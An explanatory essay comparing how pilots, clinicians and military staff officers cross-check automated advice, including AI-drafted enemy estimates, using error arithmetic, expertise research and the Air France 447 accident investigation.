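# Independent cross-check data in cockpits, clinics and military staff planning

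## What pilots, clinicians and staff officers can check against

Airline pilots, clinicians and military staff officers all work with automated advice. A flight computer works out an airliner's position and steers it along a route. Software marks suspicious spots on chest X-rays. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text a user supplies, have recently begun to draft military documents, including judgments of what an enemy force will probably do next. In all three professions a person remains responsible for the decision and is usually advised to verify the machine's answer first.

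A *cross-check* compares an automated answer with another source before anyone acts on it, and its value depends almost entirely on that source. The most useful source is an *independent reference*, whose errors have different causes from the answer's errors. In a *shared-cause error*, one fault makes several sources wrong together, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Pilots usually have several references in view. Clinicians have some at hand and get better ones later. A staff officer with an AI-drafted estimate often has only the reports the AI used to produce it.

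### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing other information. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong automated advice without checking other information, or even though that information contradicts the advice. For example, a pilot keeps following computed descent guidance while the altimeter and the distance to the runway show that the aircraft is too low. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it, such as when a radiologist overlooks a small fracture that the detection software did not mark.

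Both definitions apply to a headquarters, but only partly. An officer makes a commission error by briefing the AI draft's prediction of an attack in the north while a report of bridging equipment in the south lies unread on the same desk. If every available report agrees with a wrong draft, however, the officer has followed wrong advice, but it is hard to say what he or she neglected. The concept of automation bias rests on the assumption that better information was available, which is safer to assume in a cockpit than in a headquarters.

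### The cockpit

On most airliners, the captain's and first officer's displays take airspeed and altitude from separate probes and ports on the fuselage. A third set feeds the standby instruments, a small backup display of airspeed, altitude and attitude. If the two main displays differ, the crew know that something is wrong and can use the standby instruments to help judge which one to believe.

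Pilots also distinguish between *raw data*, which comes directly from sensors or radio beacons, and guidance, which a computer derives from that data. The bearing to a ground beacon is raw data, while the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that shows which way to steer, is guidance. A crew that suspects the navigation computer is wrong can tune a beacon and check whether the aircraft is where the computer shows it.

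The pitch and thrust tables differ from the other references because they rely on physics instead of a measurement. At a given weight, height and flap setting, a known nose angle and engine setting produce a known speed. A crew that no longer trusts any airspeed indicator can set the values in the table and be fairly sure of flying at a safe speed, even with ice in the probes.

Pilots also compare instruments with each other and check the flight computer's figures by ordinary arithmetic. Bhana (2010) collected such habits in *Trust but Verify*, a survey of 273 pilots at one major airline. One respondent compared the left, right and centre instruments. Another checked all three altimeters and, at the same time, compared the computer's arrival times and fuel figures with values worked out by traditional methods. Many asked the other pilot to confirm each entry in the flight computer. This catches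 typing mistakes well but is much less effective against a faulty sensor, since both pilots may be looking at numbers from the same probe.

Pilots may not look at a reference even when it is on the panel. One of Bhana's respondents, a check airman (a pilot who examines other pilots) with 36 years in jets, wrote that most colleagues "do not back up the automation with raw data". This is one person's impression, and the survey recorded pilots' accounts of themselves rather than their behavior in flight. Still, it suggests a failing that training can address, because the data were available.

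### The clinic

A clinician's most readily available reference is usually the material that the software processed. A radiologist who doubts a mark the software made on an X-ray can look at the X-ray, and may easily see that what the program marked as a collapsed lung is a skin fold. But if the patient moved or a rib hides a tumour, the radiologist is working from the same flawed image as the program.

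A laboratory test gives a doctor new evidence only if the software has not already used the result. For example, a program may compute an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from pulse, temperature and blood counts. A doctor who checks the alarm against the blood count is rechecking one of the program's inputs. A blood culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria from the patient's blood, is new evidence, but it takes a day or more, and the doctor may have to start treatment before then.

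For many diagnoses, a tissue sample is the closest thing to a definitive check, because a pathologist examines the cells themselves rather than an image of them. Sampling is slow and painful, and clinicians order it mainly for patients who already look suspicious, so a patient whom the software wrongly cleared may never have it. The remaining check is the later course of the illness, when a missed tumour grows large enough to cause symptoms. Learning afterwards whether a judgment was right is called *outcome feedback*. Medicine gets a good deal of it, though late and unevenly, and hospitals keep records that let someone review earlier judgments.

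### How a staff produces an enemy estimate

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, analyse it and plan for a commander. They write an *enemy estimate*, a judgment of what an enemy force can do, intends to do and is likely to do next. They then use the estimate to develop *courses of action*, which are candidate plans for reaching the commander's objective, and compare these plans before the commander decides.

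The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019, amended January 2021) and the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCRP 2-10B.1* set out the method in the same four steps. The staff first defines the area that matters and lists what it does not know about it. It then works out how terrain, weather and the civilian population will affect both sides. It fills gaps in information with assumptions, and has to make clear to the commander which conclusions rest on them. Third, it describes the enemy's organisation, equipment and preferred ways of fighting, relying heavily on evaluations by higher headquarters and other agencies if the enemy is unfamiliar. Fourth, it sets out what this enemy could do on this ground.

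The Army illustrates the fourth step with a scene based on *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, Ernest Swinton's tale of the Boer War. A Boer intelligence officer has to predict how an inexperienced British lieutenant with 50 soldiers will defend a river crossing. The lieutenant may leave the crossing unguarded until the next day and dig in at a small enclosure just beyond it, fortify the village that overlooks it, or hide his men in the riverbed, against all British doctrine. The intelligence officer ranks these options from most to least likely, and keeps the riverbed on the list because that defence would be so dangerous to the Boer attack.

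Modern staffs make the same distinction between the *most likely* and the *most dangerous* enemy course of action, though the two may be the same. The commander approves a plan that suits the most likely course and keeps options open in case the enemy chooses another. When time is short, the staff must develop at least these two enemy courses.

During planning, a staff can test whether each enemy course of action is feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinguishable from the others. The staff also draws each course as a map overlay, called the situation template, and compares the positions on it with the enemy's known doctrine. These are *coherence checks*, which test whether the parts of a judgment fit one another and the information on display. A *correspondence check* tests a judgment against the state of the world, and the staff cannot make one until the enemy acts. The U.S.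 Army acknowledges that such overlays rest largely on assumption and that nobody can predict which course the enemy will choose.

### The event template

To deal with this difficulty, the staff writes down in advance what it should see if each prediction is right. The Boer intelligence officer does a simple version of this by asking for reconnaissance of the riverbed and the village. Seeing soldiers digging in the riverbed would settle which prediction is right.

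The *event template* is the formal version, a map overlay with three main elements. Named areas of interest are places where activity, or the lack of it, would show which course the enemy has adopted. Time phase lines show when the activity should occur. Decision points are where and when the enemy commander has to commit to one option. An accompanying table, the event matrix, lists the signs to expect in each area and when to expect them. To build the template, the staff compares the enemy's options and looks for places where the activity would differ, because activity common to every option, such as tanks on a road they all require, does not help tell them apart.

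The event template is the closest thing in staff procedure to a pilot's second instrument, but it is a much weaker check. It depends on somebody watching the named area, because an unobserved area can look the same in a report as an empty one. The U.S. Army's manual on intelligence analysis, *ATP 2-33.4* (2020), treats event templates as the starting point for planning what to collect, but the Army also expects a strong opponent to obstruct collection and force commanders to decide on incomplete intelligence.

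The enemy can also mislead the staff deliberately, unlike ice that blocks an aircraft's probe. The Army's lists of standard signs of an attack include bridging equipment close to the front, the end of rehearsals and the massing of artillery. The same lists include feints and dummy minefields. Radio traffic may rise before an attack, or because the enemy wants to suggest one.

Timing is also a problem because the signs arrive after the staff has written the estimate, and some arrive after the commander has issued the order. By then friendly units have begun to move, and the enemy may respond in a way it had not planned.

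### Grading sources, and false confirmation

Until the signs arrive, the staff depends on reports, and it needs a way to say how far to trust each one. The common method in NATO countries gives every report a letter and a number. The letter grades the source and the number grades the information, as in this software project's copy of the list, *Admiralty Scale*:

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
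|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The source and the information are graded separately because a good source can pass on a mistake and a bad one can be right. In *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, pangearesearch gives the example of a report marked B2, which means the source has a strong record and the information fits other reporting, but nobody has independently confirmed it. F and 6 mean that the source or the information can't be judged, not that it is the worst. Such cases are common. NATO's *AJP-2*, the alliance's general intelligence doctrine (an older edition, with terms from 2015), urges caution about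 people who volunteer information, because the collector has no earlier reports from them with which to judge their reliability.

Grade 1 is the closest to a cross-check, but it is vulnerable to *circular reporting*, or false confirmation, in which information seems to come from several independent sources but actually comes from one. According to the encyclopedia article *Circular reporting*, this happens both through carelessness and by design. For example, a village elder tells a patrol about tanks in a wood. The patrol reports it, and a neighbouring unit repeats the report in its own summary. A third headquarters receives both and treats the tanks as confirmed by two sources, although nobody has made a new observation.

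A worked example in the U.S. Army's analysis manual shows how easily one sighting could be counted twice. A division commander asks whether an enemy division will send its tank brigade south. One of six pieces of information from the past hour describes 28 or 30 tanks in convoy, 40 kilometres north of the forward American positions. Another is "multiple-source reporting" that a tank brigade is preparing to advance south. The two support each other only if the multiple sources include something other than the sighting of that convoy.

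To find out, an analyst needs *provenance*, the record of which original source each statement comes from. Militaries sometimes remove this record for good reasons. NATO notes that protecting a source may require disguising where the information came from. It also notes that most intelligence comes from a single source, and that allied commanders depend on what member nations choose to pass on through their national cells. Two cells could pass on the same intercept in different words, and the staff that receives both might be unable to tell that they are the same.

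Careful arithmetic does not correct bad data either. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) gives the example of the American "body count" in Vietnam, a tally of enemy dead used to measure progress. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, so every chart based on them overstated enemy deaths.

### How a language model drafts these products

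A language model writes text one small piece at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. When it drafts an enemy estimate, the preceding text typically includes the order from higher headquarters, recent reports, notes on the enemy's doctrine, a description of the terrain, the required format and the officer's instructions. Often a search program first adds passages from a large store of documents. The model also draws on patterns from its training, which may include a good deal of public writing about the army in question. The officer can read the documents that went in, but there is no simple way for anyone to see what the training contributed.

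In the resulting fluent text, a statement from a report, an inference from doctrine and a plausible invention can all sound alike. Unless the system keeps each sentence linked to its source, the contents of a B2 report and an F6 report may be stated with equal confidence.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a design for a more complete system, which is not in service, and is unusually explicit about its inputs. A language model extracts the unit's tasks and purpose from the written order. Other programs process images, speech and sensor data, and the system merges their results into one picture of the enemy. It starts from a template of how the enemy's doctrine arranges a force, with command posts on high ground along the main axis of attack and artillery behind hills. It shifts these positions to fit the real terrain,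 adds the units that observers have found, and then estimates where the unseen units are. On the map, solid lines mark observed units and dashed lines mark estimated ones.

That convention gives the officer a quick indication of where the information came from, and a plain text draft could lose it. The later stages are harder to check. The system generates several enemy courses of action, estimates how probable and how threatening each one is, and plays the most likely of them against the friendly plans in a simulated battle. It then recommends a plan, with figures for its chance of success and expected losses. Those figures don't test the plan independently, because they come from the same map and the same assumptions about the enemy. If the assumptions are wrong, the simulation won't reveal it. Park and colleagues warn that plans built on a mistaken enemy prediction may fail.

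Park and colleagues report that the American military has integrated Claude, a language model from Anthropic, into its Maven Smart System, where it helps analyse intelligence and rank possible targets. *TM-40A — Maven Smart System (MSS)* (2026), an unofficial draft training manual from the U.S. Army's command for Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF), describes Maven as a single environment for several kinds of intelligence. Pooling intelligence makes it easier to notice when two reports disagree, but an officer who checks an AI draft by searching the pool may be checking it against the same reports the AI used.

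Rereading the reports is still worthwhile. It will expose an invented unit, a confused date or a missing contrary report in the model's output, much as looking at the X-ray exposes a misplaced mark, but it will not expose a false report.

Human staffs have the same trouble with evidence. Gallitelli notes that intelligence officers predict either by deduction from the enemy's doctrine or by generalising from its recent operations, and that both methods rely on the past, so they cannot show when an enemy will act unconventionally. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, likewise counts scarce information and the unpredictable behaviour of other actors among the things that make planning above the tactical level hard. There is no evident reason why a model that has learned British doctrine and receives the same scouting reports as the Boer intelligence officer would rank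 the riverbed any higher than he did, so its agreement with him would add little.

### The references compared

Some references in the table below test only how the automated answer handled its inputs. Others can show that the inputs were wrong.

| Setting | Reference | Who or what produces it | How soon it arrives | Does it share inputs with the automated answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit | Other side's instruments and standby set | Separate sensors on the same aircraft | At once | Usually not, though ice can block several probes together |
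| Cockpit | Radio beacons | Ground stations | Seconds, within range | Partly: the flight computer may use the same beacons to correct its position |
| Cockpit | Pitch and thrust tables | The manufacturer | About a minute | Not the airspeed sensors; a wrong weight figure can affect both |
| Clinic | The image | The scanner | At once | Yes |
| Clinic | Laboratory tests | The laboratory | Minutes to days | Depends on whether the software used the result |
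| Clinic | Tissue sample | A pathologist | Days | No, though the software's answer may influence who has one |
| Clinic | The patient's later course | The illness, as clinicians record it | Weeks to years | No, though treatment changes it |
| Staff | Reports behind the draft | Patrols, sensors, agents, other headquarters | At once | Yes |
| Staff | New observations in named areas of interest | Reconnaissance units and sensors | Hours to days, if at all | Not if they are fresh and from a different source; the enemy can fake what they observe |
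| Staff | What the enemy does | The enemy | Often after the decision | No, though friendly moves change it |

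## When a second source counts as independent

A source that shares inputs with an automated answer tends to agree with it whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose an AI system and an analyst answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular bridge can carry tanks, and each gets 10 wrong. The officer in charge accepts an answer whenever the two agree.

If the AI and the analyst each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, the analyst is as accurate on the questions the AI got wrong as on the others. The analyst therefore gets one of the AI's 10 mistakes wrong as well, and gets 81 of the other 90 questions right. Because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, they agree when both are wrong. They agree on 82 questions, and one of those answers, about 1.2%, is wrong.

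Now suppose the analyst repeats half of the AI's mistakes, so both are wrong on five questions. The analyst's other five mistakes fall among the 90 questions that the AI got right, which leaves 85 that both got right. They agree on 90 answers, of which five, or 5.6%, are wrong. If the analyst repeats every mistake, the two never disagree, and the agreed answers are wrong 10% of the time, the same as with no check.

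The table adds two more second sources, again for 100 questions of which the AI gets 10 wrong.

| Second source | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 10% of the time, independent | 81 | 1 | 18 | 1.2% |
| Wrong 10% of the time, repeats half of the AI's mistakes | 85 | 5 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Wrong 10% of the time, repeats all of them | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
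| Wrong 30% of the time, independent | 63 | 3 | 34 | 4.5% |
| A tossed coin | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10% |

Suppose one source is wrong three times as often as the AI, but independently, while another is as accurate as the AI but repeats half of its mistakes. Checking the AI against the first source leaves fewer errors among the agreed answers. For example, if the AI makes a claim about a bridge, a tired sentry who has seen the bridge may be a more useful check than an excellent analyst who has read the same report as the AI.

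The coin is completely independent but adds nothing, because it carries no information about the bridge. C. I. Lewis made the same point about witnesses in 1946. As *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* recounts, he argued that agreement can't raise the probability of a claim unless each report has some credibility of its own. Formal proofs since the 1990s support this conclusion. They hold only under certain conditions, which Poston (2021) explores in *Coherence & Confirmation*, but the case of two sources and one question is simple enough that the coin example is sufficient.

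An officer who checks an AI draft by rereading the reports behind it is roughly in the position of the analyst who repeats half of the mistakes. Suppose the AI gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, five because it misread a report and five because the report was false. A careful reader avoids the AI's misreadings but makes a few others, and believes the same false reports. If both improve until each misreads one report instead of five, each is wrong six times in 100. They share five of those errors, so the answers they agree on are still wrong 5.1% of the time. Better reading hardly helps, because most of the remaining errors are in the reports themselves. Asking a second language model may not help much either, since models can make the same mistakes.

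These percentages average over all agreed answers, but agreed warnings of attack are wrong more often because attacks are uncommon. Suppose attacks occur in 100 of 2,000 two-day periods, and two independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time. Both correctly predict 81 of the 100 attacks. Both also predict an attack in 19 of the 1,900 quiet periods, so 19% of their agreed warnings are false. If the second source is still wrong 10% of the time but repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 85 agreed warnings are true and 95 are false, so more than half of the warnings that the officer would call "confirmed" are wrong.

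### Correspondence and coherence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond treated correspondence (accuracy) and coherence (logical consistency) as separate standards for a judgment. A person can meet only the first with a lucky guess, or only the second with a well-constructed lie.

Early pilots relied almost entirely on correspondence, matching their judgments to what they could see outside. Airmail pilots followed railway tracks and avoided cloud, where their senses would mislead them. The crew of a modern airliner may see nothing outside until shortly before landing, and they spend most of the flight comparing displays. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who studies pilots, argued in 2009 that coherence, or agreement among the displays, has become the main route to correspondence in such a cockpit. Instruments are now reliable enough that their readings are nearly always true, so a wrong reading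 or setting usually conflicts with something else on the panel. If the altitude, speed, engine settings and selected mode fit together and fit the phase of flight, the crew can be fairly sure that the aircraft is where the displays show it.

Mosier attached conditions to this argument. The pilot has to know the system well enough to notice when readings conflict, and some conflicts are easy to miss, because the same digits can mean an angle of descent in one mode and a rate of descent in another. The displays also leave things out, so an approach can look perfectly consistent and still be unsafe because a truck has stalled on the runway. The argument fails too when one cause disables several sensors at once, as accident investigators have sometimes found.

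Intelligence reports fall far short of the main condition. A manufacturer can test an altimeter against known pressures, but nobody can test a new informant this way. Physical laws relate an airliner's instrument readings to one another, while only the enemy's habits connect bridging equipment to an attack, and habits change. An enemy officer planning a deception also works hard to make the false radio traffic agree with the dummy vehicles.

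Drafting also adds some coherence, because a person or a model that turns 40 scattered reports into two pages of prose will tend to leave out the odd report that doesn't fit. The result reads well, and readers trust it more than they should. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, point out that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is rather than how good it is, so evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy" makes them too confident.

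Coherence checks are still worth making because they can reveal errors without a new source. If a draft puts the same battalion in two places 60 kilometres apart at the same hour, at least one statement is false. An officer learns much less from finding no contradictions. Even philosophers who think that beliefs are justified by fitting together mostly don't hold that fitting together makes them true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*.

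### The officer's own judgment as a second source

When no new observation is available, the only second source may be the officer's own sense of what the enemy will do, which could be very informative or no better than a coin toss.

Daniel Kahneman had spent a career showing how experts go wrong, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions very fast. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. They concluded that people can trust it under two conditions. The environment has to be regular, with stable relationships between signs a person could identify and what happens next. The expert also needs enough chance to learn those relationships, through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, though at first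 they could not explain how. Forecasters of individual share prices fail the first condition, and no amount of practice makes up for that.

Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same category as poker, as uncertain but regular enough for good moves to improve the odds. That is encouraging for staff officers, but a poker player sees thousands of hands and learns the result of each within minutes, while an officer may help to write only a handful of real enemy estimates in a career. The same article draws on a 1992 review by James Shanteau of professions in which experience does and doesn't produce skill. Shanteau listed photo interpreters, livestock judges and test pilots among those in which it does, and intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and court judges among those in which it doesn't. He thought it helped when the object of study doesn't change, as with a photograph.

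Most experts are good at some parts of their work and poor at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Intelligence analysts, for example, may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments but only late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term failures. So an officer who is usually right about where a battalion will halt tonight may feel just as sure, with far less reason, about what its commander wants to do next week. The officer's confidence therefore doesn't help show which judgment is more reliable.

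A person's judgment, then, isn't necessarily safer than a machine's. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgments with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no real difference. The formulas' main advantage was consistency. A language model differs from these formulas, and enemy intent is a poor subject for a formula anyway, because Kahneman and Klein's requirements for building one include a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that won't soon change. When an officer disagrees with a draft, one of the two is wrong, but the officer doesn't yet know which.

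Plentiful feedback can also be misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician in the early 20th century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. The physician felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands, predicted typhoid, and was invariably right because the hands spread the disease from patient to patient. Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied to the judgment it concerns, and *wicked* if feedback is missing, poor or misleading.

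Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which people learn a lesson with the setting in which they apply it. The lesson can mislead when the two differ systematically. In one of their examples, a manager hires only applicants with high test scores and so never finds out how the others would have done. A military staff has the same problem if a draft predicts an attack in the north, all the reconnaissance drones go north, and nobody learns what was happening in the south. In another example, the people hired get excellent mentors, which makes the test look better than it is. A military prediction can instead look worse than it was if the staff warns of an attack, the commander reinforces, and the enemy calls it off. The warning may have been right, but it would be recorded as a false alarm. More experience of this kind won't necessarily help, because every case is distorted.

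Hogarth and colleagues recommend building kind environments on purpose. In Hogarth's experiments with Emre Soyer, people who watched simulated outcomes one after another became quite accurate on probability problems that most people get wrong. A staff exercise can do something similar, since the instructor knows the outcome. Its weak point is how well it matches real operations, because the officers learn to predict an enemy the instructor invented.

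### Puzzles, mysteries and "fit"

Some questions about the enemy may have no answer yet. Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles* calls a question a *puzzle* if an answer exists, even if nobody can find it, and a *mystery* if the answer depends on future interactions among many factors. The number of tanks in a wood is a puzzle, but whether an undecided brigade commander will attack on Thursday is a mystery, and having every document from the enemy's headquarters wouldn't resolve it.

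In *Fighting with Data*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) uses this distinction, taken from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, to argue that reliability is the wrong standard for AI predictions of enemy intent. Engineers usually call a system reliable if it has passed technical tests, works across varied conditions, has a good record and satisfies experts. That standard suits a program that identifies tanks in images, because an operator can look at the image, see that the "tank" is a tractor, and have the program retrained.

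A prediction of what the enemy will do can't be checked against anything observable when it is made. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, adds that such predictions may remain open to dispute even afterwards, because a plan that failed may have been the best one available and a plan that worked may have rested on a meaningless correlation. Pfaff's example is Ulysses Grant, who abandoned his supply lines in the Vicksburg campaign of the American Civil War, a step that subordinates such as William Sherman would not have taken. Grant captured Vicksburg, but Pfaff thinks he may have been gambling under political pressure, and the victory doesn't settle whether he was. Pfaff's second complaint about reliability, borrowed from John Zerilli and colleagues, is that people watch a system less closely the more often it is right.

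Pfaff's alternative is *fit*, an idea from biology. A mosquito understands very little, but its senses and habits suit its surroundings well enough for the species to survive. Pfaff would have commanders ask whether the whole arrangement of people, models, data and procedures suits the operation in the same way. *Representational fit* concerns whether the picture of the situation is accurate, is detailed enough and shows how uncertain it is. *Inferential fit* concerns whether the explanations account for the evidence, are coherent and help someone decide. *Output and adaptive fit* concerns whether good decisions follow and whether the system revises its conclusions when events go against them. Staffs would score all of this in every decision cycle and watch the trend. The reasoning throughout is *abduction*, which means provisionally accepting the most plausible explanation available.

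Fit, too, shows mainly in results. Pfaff concedes that a staff can fully assess how good a decision was only after carrying it out, and raises the question of whether anyone could know that a system fits when its surroundings keep changing. Pfaff's answer is that a commander needs only a good enough fit, meaning a better one than the enemy's. But a staff finds out whose fit is better by fighting. Evolution can work without foresight because enormous numbers of mosquitoes can die in the process, and an army has far fewer brigades to lose.

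The measures a staff could apply beforehand are largely coherence checks. Officers would score a hypothesis for how well it explains the available evidence and matches the system's model of the battlefield. If the enemy has planted the evidence, the planted story will score well. *Cognitive resonance*, which Pfaff adopts from Attila Putnoki and Tamás Orosz, looks even worse as a ground for trust. It measures how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's own preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). Pfaff warns elsewhere in the monograph that judging AI output by experience can reinforce people's biases, and a high resonance score seems to invite exactly that. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, a second source scores higher for repeating the first one's mistakes.

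Pfaff may also give up on reliability too early. One failed forecast proves very little, but if a staff attaches a 70% probability to each of 100 predictions and only 40 come true, something is wrong with the staff's forecasting, whether the questions were puzzles or mysteries. Some intelligence services have kept scores like this. Pfaff has a fair reply, that past performance is a poor guide to a new situation, and a new war is a very unfamiliar one. But the same objection applies equally to a record of good fit.

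These objections don't apply to the parts of the proposal that a staff can test without knowing what the enemy will do. An officer can give the system a report that contradicts its estimate and see whether the estimate changes. A system that ignores the report is faulty whatever the enemy does later, and so is one that changes its estimate at every rumour. An officer can also check whether a draft marks its guesses as guesses. These tests help a staff choose and design a system, but they don't show whether today's prediction is right.

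### An attack along the northern road

Suppose an AI draft contains the sentence "An enemy brigade will attack along the northern road within 48 hours." That sentence contains several claims, and an officer can check some of them much more fully than others.

The sentence assumes that the brigade exists, that it is in a wood about 40 kilometres up the road, and that the bridges on the way are standing. These are puzzles about present facts, so an independent source can test them today. A drone flight over the wood would be enough, provided that the draft didn't rely on an earlier flight by the same drone and that the shapes under the nets are real vehicles. A radar or heat sensor is a better second source than another camera, because a decoy that fools one camera will probably fool another.

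The sentence also assumes the brigade is capable of reaching the friendly positions and attacking in time. An officer with a map can work out how long the column needs on that road at night, how much fuel it will burn and whether the bridges can carry tanks. This is something like a pilot's pitch and thrust table, because the calculation doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. It is worth doing by hand or with proper software, since Pfaff notes that a language model without calculating and mapping tools will guess at terrain and movement rates. Capability also depends on present facts that are harder to see from the air, such as how many of the tanks still run. Finding that the brigade can't get there in 48 hours would refute the prediction, but finding that it can is only weak support, because it could probably attack along two other roads as well.

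Enemy intent is harder to check. If the enemy commander has already decided, an intercepted order or a captured officer might reveal the decision, but either could be a plant, and commanders change their minds. If the commander hasn't decided, there is no decision to intercept. That leaves indirect evidence from the signs on the event template, and the value of a sign depends on how often it would also appear in a feint. Suppose the staff thinks a real attack and a feint are equally likely. Bridging equipment arrives near the front, which the staff would expect in 80% of real attacks and 60% of feints. The probability of a real attack rises only from 50% to 57%. If the staff instead sees large stocks of artillery ammunition, which it expects in 80% of real attacks and 20% of feints, the probability rises to 80%. Signs that are hard to fake are therefore the ones worth looking for. The percentages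 are the staff's estimates, though, and are usually not based on counts of past cases.

The enemy may also react to friendly moves. The draft predicts that the enemy brigade will attack along the northern road, but that may be true only if the road stays lightly held. If the commander reads the draft and sends a tank battalion there, the enemy may stay put or go south. Even an independent source can't test this in advance, because it depends on a choice the friendly commander hasn't made. A war game can explore the possibilities, but it usually shares the draft's assumptions about the enemy. The most an officer can do is ask for one prediction if the battalion moves and another if it doesn't.

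Checking facts about the brigade can raise confidence in the prediction only so far. Suppose the officer is 90% sure that the brigade is where the draft puts it, and 90% sure that, if so, it can attack in time. The officer also puts the chance that the commander intends to attack, given that the brigade can, at 60%, and the chance that the attack goes ahead after friendly forces have moved at 80%. Multiplying the four gives 39%. A good day's reconnaissance and a careful calculation might raise each of the first two to 99%, which would bring the whole prediction to 47%. Even certainty about both would bring it only to 48%. But if the drone finds the wood empty, the officer can cut the sentence right away.

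## Accident and incident investigations in aviation

Flight recorders store instrument readings, control movements and the pilots' voices, so investigators can often see whether and how a crew used the references in front of it. Accident reports also describe surprised crews in real danger, a situation that is hard to reproduce in a simulator.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. It was in cloud at night, and the captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. The A330 measures airspeed with three probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and the readings from all three began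 to fail within about four seconds.

The autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control did the same a few seconds later. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The copilots noticed quickly. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the monitoring copilot said "we've lost the speeds", and the one flying remarked on it at about the same time.

The crew could still fly by pitch and thrust, because the attitude display, which shows how far the nose is above the horizon, does not use the speed probes. The procedure for unreliable airspeed gave a nose angle and thrust to set from memory before looking up the exact values. At this height, the angle was five degrees. Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees to 11 within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. When the BEA simulated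 the first 50 seconds without the pilot's control inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its nose angle and height changed very little. The crew would soon have had to add thrust, because the engines were running at 84% of their rated fan speed and level flight needed 95%.

The monitoring copilot tried to cross-check. He told the pilot flying "according to all three you're climbing", which suggests he had compared the altimeters, and asked him several times to descend. The nose came down to about six degrees, but the aircraft kept climbing. The monitoring copilot then switched his colleague's display to the third source of speed data, which is sensible when a single probe has failed. But the third probe was still blocked, and the original source was about to recover, so the switch left a false speed in front of the pilot flying for longer.

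Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and sounded for 54 seconds. A stall warning means that the wing is meeting the air at too steep an angle and will soon lose lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. Neither copilot mentioned the warning, and the pilot flying kept raising the nose. About 15 seconds into the warning, all three speed displays were correct again and agreed on 185 knots. The crew had just seen the displays fail together, so their agreement alone was weak evidence that they were right. The nose angle would have confirmed the low speed, because the nose was soon 16 degrees up at 38,000 feet, and the aircraft could not hold its speed at that angle and altitude.

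The BEA suggested several reasons why the pilot did not lower the nose. The flight director bars had disappeared and returned several times, and at times they directed him to raise it. The unreliable-airspeed procedure called for switching them off. He may also have mistaken the shaking caused by the stall for a sign of flying too fast. The stall warning also became misleading. Its computers discard angle-of-attack data when the measured speed is very low, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall and started again when he lowered the nose. Hogarth and colleagues would call this wicked feedback, though here it took effect within seconds.

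The captain returned after about a minute and a half and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died. The recorder did not store the speed on the right-hand display, so the investigators know only roughly what the pilot flying saw and can offer only possible accounts of his reasoning.

### Thirteen earlier airspeed failures

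To find out whether this crew was unusual, the BEA studied 13 earlier cases, from five airlines, in which A330s and closely related A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The false readings lasted up to three minutes and 20 seconds without a break, and the autopilot disconnected every time. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, and every crew later re-engaged the autopilot.

Four crews did not identify the problem. Two of them thought that the sensors measuring the wing's angle to the air disagreed, and two considered the speeds "erroneous rather than unreliable". The distinction mattered because the title of the procedure referred to unreliable airspeed. In a wider set of 17 crew accounts, some pilots explained that they did not think the procedure applied because they were sure the readings were wrong.

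The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied the procedure or its memorised first steps. The evidence is partly indirect. The flight directors came back by themselves, so apparently nobody had switched them off. Thrust often stayed locked longer than it would have if a pilot had set it by hand, and nobody tried to set the nose at five degrees.

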